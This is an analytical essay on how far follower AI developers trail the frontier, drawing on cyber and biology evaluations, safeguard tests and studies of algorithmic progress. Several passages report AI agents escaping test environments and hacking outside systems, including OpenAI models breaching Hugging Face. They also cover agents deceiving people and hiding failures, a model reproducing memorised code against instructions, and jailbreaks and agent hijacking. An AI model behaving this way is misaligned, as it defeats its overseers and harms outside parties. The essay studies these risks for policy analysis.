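METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A lag of L months then means that the leader can handle tasks 2^(L/3.6) times as long:

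- With a four-month lag, the factor is about 2.2. If the leader's horizon is 24 hours, the follower's is about 11.
- With a seven-month lag, the factor is a little under 4, and the follower's horizon is about 6 hours.

The same lag used to correspond to a smaller gap. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would make a four-month lag a factor of only 1.5. Mozilla used METR data to estimate a lag of 4.4 months and a factor of 1.74, which corresponds to a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. At the November rate, 4.4 months would be a factor of 2.3.

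Progress inside the leading companies may now be even faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the frontier moves twice as fast, a follower that stays four months behind is twice as far behind in capability. If the frontier then stopped, the follower would need eight months to catch up at its old speed.

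These conversions depend on the doubling time, which is less uncertain than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that shifted the leader's and the follower's horizons by the same factor would not change the ratio between them.

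But equal ratios don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI models have almost as much trouble with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so the problem affects comparisons with old models more than comparisons between today's leaders and followers.

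A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart implies. If horizons in real work double more slowly, a four-month lag makes less practical difference than a factor of 2.2 suggests.

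### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these comparisons use release dates, but a company can have a model for months before releasing it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. They also estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos model and the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, assuming that training ended in mid-February. A follower that matched the best public model could therefore still be about four to seven months behind the leader's best internal model.

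Followers have unreleased models too, so only the leaders' extra release delay should be added to the lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that more thorough safety testing by American companies could add about a month to the gap. Cloutier and colleagues point out that long release delays existed before the agent era, so they are a poor explanation for the faster catch-up during it.

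If leading developers stop training, followers have to catch up to the leaders' unreleased models, not just their public ones, to take the lead. A pause on releases alone will shrink the lag measured between public models, even while the actual lag grows.

### Looking back and looking forward

Lag is measured backward from the follower's release and catch-up time forward from the leader's, so once a follower has matched a particular model, both equal the time between the two releases. Nobody has matched the newest closed models yet, so the catch-up time for those models has to be forecast.

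*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* forecast that Chinese models would catch up to Mythos Preview roughly nine to eleven months after its announcement on April 7, 2026, compared with a lag of about five months. Much of the difference arises because the longer figures start at the announcement, more than three months before the forecast appeared in July. Moonshot's own trend pointed to December 23, about five months after the forecast, and the overall Chinese trend to March 7, 2027, nearly eight months after. Measured from July, the catch-up time was therefore about one to one and a half times the lag.

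Raschka's data allow a rough check of the forecast. Claude Fable 5, whose estimated ECI score was within about a point of Mythos Preview's, came out on June 9. By the time Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the model had passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index. That was less than five months after Fable 5 came out and about seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. This is faster than the forecast, although the forecast used the ECI, on which Moonshot's previous model had looked further behind.

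## Tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards

The usual objection to a partial pause assumes that followers will soon build dangerous models and will take fewer precautions than the leaders would. General benchmarks don't directly test either assumption. Testers have gathered the most evidence on hacking, where the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by roughly four to seven months in 2026, similar to their lag in general capability.

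### The lag in hacking skills

The most detailed comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, taking programs apart to see how they work, and breaking encryption. The easiest 18 tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight usually require a specialist with at least ten years' experience.

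Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in hacking.

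AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The new range leaves out DeepSeek's result on the simulated network, which implies a lag of more than seven months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long task. AISI probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its setup to them.

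The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task to Opus 4.6's $15.17, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 to Opus 4.5's $12.50. AISI used other companies to host the open-weight models, so real costs may differ. At the advertised prices, an attacker could make about 70 full-length attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help if the model fails at random, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

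The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate in a different way. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combined several hacking benchmarks using item response theory, the method behind the ECI. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In general capability it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so it was closer to the frontier in hacking than in other skills.

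The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched in these tests all date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Their lead shows on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build exploits, programs or inputs that use a software flaw to break into a system. Its 41 tasks use real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

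### Have followers matched the April jump?

In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot released over the summer. On average, it reached step 17 of a simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it six and seven times. On ExploitBench, the leading American models could run any code they liked on the target, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 could not do so in any.

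Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced on August 14, came closer. Epoch AI tracks hacking skills with a version of the ECI built from about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test how well models construct exploits. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mythos Preview scored 165. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* therefore put the lag at six to seven months. By then the best closed models had reached 171, though Epoch AI warns that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

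CAISI put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Much of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate arises because Epoch counted back from October, two months after Z.ai announced the model. Measured from the announcement, the lag in Epoch's scores is about four to five months.

Followers look weaker when an attack has many stages. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of the company's long scenarios but completed none of them. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model less reliable than Opus 4.6, though with a similar overall range of skills. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 such scenarios at least once, which AsiaOne reports was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available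 model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

| Tester | Follower | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | More than 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined hacking benchmarks | 4 |
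| CAISI, as reported by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | Hacking assessment | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index, in October | 6–7 |

A few months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag in building exploits, but the lag in carrying out a whole attack is probably longer. The scores may also overstate the abilities of followers' models. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to, which let it reach correct answers without working them out.

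### From test networks to real attacks

The simulated network is much easier to attack than a well-protected company's network. It has no defenders or defensive software, an attacker is not penalized for setting off alarms, and its designers included a route to the goal. The models also start with access to the network. UK AISI / CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's one complete success that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it access.

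These simplifications help leading and trailing developers' models alike, so they distort estimates of absolute danger more than the comparison. They could still hide part of the gap, because a model that succeeds once in ten attempts can keep trying in a simulation, whereas a real defender might notice a failed attempt and block the model.

Researchers have also tested GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits on current software, not only on benchmark puzzles. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code for its security fixes before the fixes reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use this interval to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

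An exploit is still only one part of an attack. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that in the Firefox case, the attacker also has to get people to visit a malicious website. Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, had argued a few weeks earlier that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. If so, Lambert reasoned, an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster.

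By October 30, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and more reports of hacking, Lambert was less comfortable with the word "fine" but largely stood by the argument. Neither the quiet month nor the busy one shows whether the argument is right, because attackers may need time to adopt a new model, and a rise in attacks doesn't show which models they used. Some attackers were already using freely available AI tools before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

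### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is much more limited. CAISI asked models sensitive biological questions and recorded how often they answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models in the test, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measured the model's safeguards but not its knowledge.

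The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. Biology tasks done on a computer can't show whether the model would help someone do the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. The hacking results can't show this either, because AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities.

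The same lag could matter more in biology than in hacking. Software companies can often fix a flaw within days or weeks, so a few months' warning is useful. In a July statement for Anthropic, Amodei worries that capable models could make it quick to turn viruses into weapons, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. If that is right, a lead of four to seven months gives defenders little time to prepare, with or without a pause.

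### Why no one can recall a released model

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Nobody can see what people do with copies on their own machines. Before release, a developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo this training easily. Even in unaltered models, refusals hardly hindered the testers.

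AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before equally capable models become available without safeguards. Under a partial pause, defenders would lose this head start as followers caught up, and attackers could eventually download models as good as the defenders' best. But attackers would also have to wait longer for more powerful models, because followers would have to develop them without a leader to copy.

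Open-weight models help defenders too. Organisations can run them without sending confidential data to an AI company, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's escaped models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Amodei also doubts that wide access favours defenders, but wants developers to settle the question by testing open and closed models before release. That would probably require China's cooperation, since tests required by only some countries would not cover models released elsewhere.

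### Do followers take fewer precautions?

Tests of safeguards against misuse mostly support the view that the developers who could catch up during a partial pause are less careful. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will test for and how they will respond. Z.ai published none for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. The same article cites Graham Webster of Stanford University, who finds that China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

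In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers found similar weaknesses in other Chinese models. In July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had attempted all the hacking they requested, despite its safeguards. Moonshot later published the model's weights. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the licence restricts some commercial uses, such as selling access to the model without a separate agreement with Moonshot.

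CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are more mixed. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, and well-known tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused to build exploits when the request didn't sound malicious. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it resisted attacks tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the American closed models.

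As a precaution, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. It then released them under a licence that allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, still require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

A two-week delay gives defenders some warning but little time to repair what they find. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, and organisations can't install that many fixes in two weeks. Z.ai responded to the danger without giving up open release.

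All these safeguards protect against misuse by customers and strangers. They would not restrain a government that had its own copy of a model or could order a developer to remove the restrictions. Amodei worries more about this, and thinks the most dangerous model could be one a Chinese developer trains in secret for the army and security services. Better refusals in Chinese models would make little difference to someone who objects to a partial pause mainly because China's government might take the lead.

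### The leaders' own record

The leading developers have a worse record of keeping their own models under control. In July 2026, an attack on Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI test. Refusals and customer monitoring didn't help, because they protect the public from users. Stopping the development of more capable models early enough might have prevented the breach.

*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that, like OpenAI, Anthropic and independent security researchers disclosed cases of agents escaping from test environments and hacking into outside systems. In September, Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents built on Chinese models had deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. But according to AsiaOne, Reuters found no evidence that these agents had escaped their operators'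 control on their own, as agents at American companies had.

This doesn't show that Chinese developers contain their models better. American companies have the most capable agents, so the most serious escapes would probably happen there first. American companies may also disclose more. Outsiders know about the Hugging Face breach, for example, partly because OpenAI announced it. Chinese developers could have had similar incidents without reporting or noticing them.

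The leaders' safeguards against misuse are not all strong either. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's refusals on almost any subject. Google can fix such weaknesses because it controls access to Gemini.

There is therefore good evidence that followers are less careful about preventing misuse by the public, but whether they are less careful about loss of control is largely untested. None of these studies compares how securely leaders and followers run their own most capable models. That comparison would matter more as a pause went on, because followers that caught up with today's best models would be testing agents about as capable as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

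## Case histories of copied breakthroughs and studies of algorithmic progress

Nobody knows how fast followers would advance if the leaders stopped, because the leaders have never stopped. But developers have often copied one another's breakthroughs, and the best-documented cases show what the copiers needed from the original developer and what they could supply themselves. Studies of algorithmic progress help show how much new ideas contribute compared with extra compute.

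### GPT-3 and its successors

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, then the most capable language model. The paper gave the model's design and training settings, but OpenAI did not release the weights or training code. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, worked out how long others took to match it. DeepMind, which belongs to Google, had a better model within seven months but didn't publish it for another year, so OpenAI's lead was much shorter than it looked from outside. Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, and let approved researchers download the weights. The research collective EleutherAI also tried but had not succeeded by late 2022.

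Meta spent an estimated $6 million on compute for its copy, including trial runs, compared with an estimated $49 million for OpenAI's original. Newer chips, up to six times as efficient, explain part of the saving. Meta's core team was also smaller, with 11 people to OpenAI's 25. These figures are rough, and many of the study's estimates have uncertainty ranges that span a factor of ten.

For most developers, the main obstacle was compute, followed by expertise. The lack of published training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data, but they hadn't realised how useful such a large model would be. Rethink Priorities estimates that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have discovered this about six months later, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. DeepMind and Google were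 presumably the most likely to do so. A pause that bound all the leaders would have stopped DeepMind and Google too, so developers further behind might have needed longer than six months.

### AlphaFold 2

In late 2020, DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes far more accurately than earlier programs. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team published its version, RoseTTAFold, on July 15, 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full method. Until then, outsiders knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained the program.

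Anson Ho's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares RoseTTAFold with AlphaFold 2. On a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. RoseTTAFold took roughly 1.4 × 10^21 arithmetic operations to train, about half as many as AlphaFold 2.

The academics needed only 64 graphics chips for four weeks. A model like GPT-3 took at least 70 times as much compute, which helps explain why no university had matched it alone two years after its publication. Secrecy about methods gives a leader little protection when a capable team can afford the training.

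### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, but did not publish the details. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 about four months later. It already had a strong base model, DeepSeek-V3, so it only had to add the reasoning.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and o1 about ten times as many. The figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little to the total.

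Ho has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement. If so, a rival at the frontier can copy a major advance in weeks, and a company that pauses alone can't expect its past discoveries to keep it ahead for long.

### Why it helps to know that something works

Many research ideas fail, and a developer that abandons one can't always tell whether the idea was wrong or the attempt was poor. Once a rival succeeds, followers know the approach is worth more money and attempts. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister showed it was possible.

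During a pause, a developer catching up to the leaders would still know roughly what is achievable, though it might know little about models they never released. To move past the leaders, it would have to bet on ideas that nobody has shown to work.

To catch up, even a follower that understood a method perfectly would have to train a new model, which Epoch AI suggests might take three months. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying evidently doesn't spare them most of the research.

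### How fast training becomes more efficient

The standard estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as developers use larger models and more training text. It also falls over time for a model of a given size, because methods improve. In simplified form, their equation is

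L = (A / N^α) exp(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) exp(−b(Y − Y₀)).

L is the loss, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, Y is the year and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants a and b describe how quickly better methods reduce the loss, and the other constants describe the effect of scale. Better methods have the same effect as growing the model at a rate of a/α a year and the training text at a rate of b/β a year. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so adding the two rates gives the growth rate of "effective compute" from better methods alone.

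Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, training becomes about 2.7 times as efficient each year. Extra compute still contributed more to progress than better methods did. The estimate covers only the initial training on text, not later stages such as the reasoning training behind o1.

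This rate gives a rough idea of what followers would lose if the leaders stopped making discoveries. The table, an illustration made for this text, shows how many months a follower with a tenth of a leader's training compute would need to match the leader's current model. It assumes that the follower starts with equally good methods, and it takes the full rate of improvement from Ho and colleagues. The top row uses the fivefold yearly growth that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for the models trained with the most compute.

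| Yearly growth in follower's compute | Methods improve at full rate | Methods improve at half the rate | Methods don't improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 11 months | 13 months | 17 months |
| Twofold | 16 months | 23 months | 40 months |
| None | 28 months | 56 months | Never |

Losing every new idea delays the follower by about six months if its compute grows fivefold each year, but by two years if its compute only doubles each year. The leaders' discoveries therefore matter most to followers that can't get many more chips.

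All these times are longer than the four-to-seven-month lags in most of the 2026 measurements. Followers may have more than a tenth of the leaders' compute for individual training runs, even if their total budgets are much smaller. They may also have better methods than those assumed in the table, or have saved compute by training on the leaders' outputs.

### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

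An average rate of progress can hide large differences between developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested individual improvements by changing one part of a small model at a time and measuring how much compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested improvements made training about eight times as efficient as with an LSTM, the main type of language model before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives almost 22, but the combined gain was smaller because some improvements overlap.

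They then trained LSTMs and transformers, which replaced LSTMs, at a range of sizes. The transformer was about eight times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total efficiency gain of about 3,400 times from all improvements since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from two changes, the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. For very small training runs, the total gain could be as little as 20 times.

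The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. The study also left out reasoning training and didn't test improvements in data. But if the pattern holds, limits on compute slow a follower, which gets less benefit from known methods and may overlook good new ones because they look unremarkable in small experiments.

But the same pattern means a follower that gains compute will get more out of methods that are already public. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress would therefore continue during a pause, even if no one discovered anything new.

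### Shared methods and private ones

A pause can only deprive followers of knowledge that would otherwise have reached them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates methods that spread through the industry from those specific to one developer. At the frontier, compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period studied, while shared methods made training 7.5 times as efficient. Differences in developers' own technology changed the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of up to 61. Methods therefore seem to spread more slowly than many people assume.

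The slow spread of leaders' private methods has opposing effects on catch-up times. Followers without those methods start further back, but they also lose less when the leaders stop, because the methods weren't reaching them anyway.

Later estimates of the overall rate vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a gain of 3.2 times a year (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8), based on the falling price of running open-weight models after removing the effect of better hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, and no growth in it, would need about 25 months to match the leader's current model at the lowest of these rates and under seven months at the highest.

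### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two ways that better methods and cheaper chips help everyone who trains models. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model each year. Both ideas come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data.

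Together, the two effects explain how capabilities can spread without the leaders losing their lead. By the time a smaller developer can afford last year's best model, the same improvements have helped the largest developers build a better one. The largest developers have also increased their spending faster than others, which adds to their advantage.

A leader that pauses gives up the performance effect, while its followers still benefit from both effects. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar situation when a technology reaches a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits were already more than 99% accurate in the early 2000s, so further improvements hardly helped the leaders and everyone else could catch up. A partial pause limits only the leaders, so followers can eventually overtake them.

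A pause might also slow the access effect. If methods improve at the rate Ho and colleagues found and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the cost of training a model to a given level falls by a factor of ten in about 21 months. With better chips alone, that would take more than six and a half years. The time under a pause would fall between these two figures, depending on how many of the new methods come from the developers that stop. Developers far behind the frontier would therefore wait longer before they could train today's best models themselves, although they could still download any that others released.

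Leading developers already publish much less than they once did. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, algorithmic advances now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies. A pause would prevent few papers from being published, and it could increase spillover for a while if frustrated researchers left for developers that were still training models.

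### Do developers with less compute innovate faster?

Followers would overtake a paused leader sooner if a shortage of chips made them more inventive. DeepSeek is the usual example, because it has developed several efficient techniques with limited compute. A developer with small training runs can also try unusual ideas at less financial risk than a frontier developer, whose failed experiments may waste an enormous amount of money.

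In Epoch AI's April 2026 essay, Ho argues that developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute probably innovate more slowly. AI companies use most of the compute they buy for experiments, so those with less can test fewer ideas. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. The most important advances, including modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

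That record doesn't prove compute was the cause, because Google and OpenAI also had exceptional researchers and an early start. Ho concedes that early versions of some of these ideas may not have needed much compute. Ho doubts that copying closes much of a tenfold gap in compute, because the leaders can copy from Chinese companies too, and thinks training on the leaders' outputs helps more.

Ho's argument is about whether followers can compete with leaders that keep advancing. During a pause, followers could take the lead even if they innovated much more slowly than the leaders used to, as long as they didn't stop. If Ho is right, followers innovate more slowly on their own than the leaders did, but the argument doesn't show how much more slowly.

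### AI that speeds up AI research

Leading developers may now have an advantage that earlier leaders lacked, because their best models help build the next ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating this at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

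Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, so it evidently believes that rivals could still learn a good deal from it.

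In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as progress quickens, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put the speed-up at about 12 times.

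Other observers doubt that AI explains so much. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 could be a later instance of the same jump. If so, Anthropic took about a year to get the full benefit of a technique it had reportedly reproduced within two weeks. How quickly a follower copies the basic method might then be a poor guide to how soon it can use that method as well as the leader does.

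*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that the decline sped up because OpenAI, after struggling for two years to scale up pretraining, solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once.

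If METR is right about the cause, a company that pauses alone now falls further behind than it would have before. At 1.9 times the old speed, rivals make as much progress in six months as they used to in eleven. A company that kept training but stopped using AI in its research would also fall behind. Losing 80% of the speedup would leave it at about 60% of its rivals' speed, or nearly 80% if rivals are moving at only 1.4 times the old speed.

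Followers could also benefit from AI research assistants. The best open-weight models of mid-2026 roughly matched models the leaders had released around the start of the year, when Anthropic's progress was already accelerating. But followers have less compute for running such models. Epoch AI expects that companies able to run more copies of the best models could widen their lead even if the compute gap stayed the same.

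So far, the measured lag has not grown as much as it would have if only the leaders had doubled their speed. A follower that was three and a half months behind in October 2025 and kept its old speed while the leaders doubled theirs would have been almost eight months behind a year later. Raschka's estimate for early December 2026 was about three months, although it uses a different index and only public models. Either the frontier as a whole has sped up by much less than a factor of two, or followers have sped up too. If followers have sped up, some of their extra speed may come from the leaders' newest models, which a pause would stop improving, and some from the followers' own AI systems, which would keep helping them.

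## Experiments and account records on distillation

Followers may have kept up with a faster-moving frontier in 2026 partly through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of the leaders' models. Public experiments give a rough idea of how much compute this saves, and American companies have published counts of how often Chinese developers queried their models. How much of the followers' progress depends on distillation is still disputed.

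### From a stronger model's answers to a trained one

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a huge collection, much of it taken from the internet. Developers then refine it, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good solutions to problems. American companies pay experts in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and finance to write these solutions. A distiller instead sends the problems to a stronger model, the teacher, throws out the poor answers, and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest.

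AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small case. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

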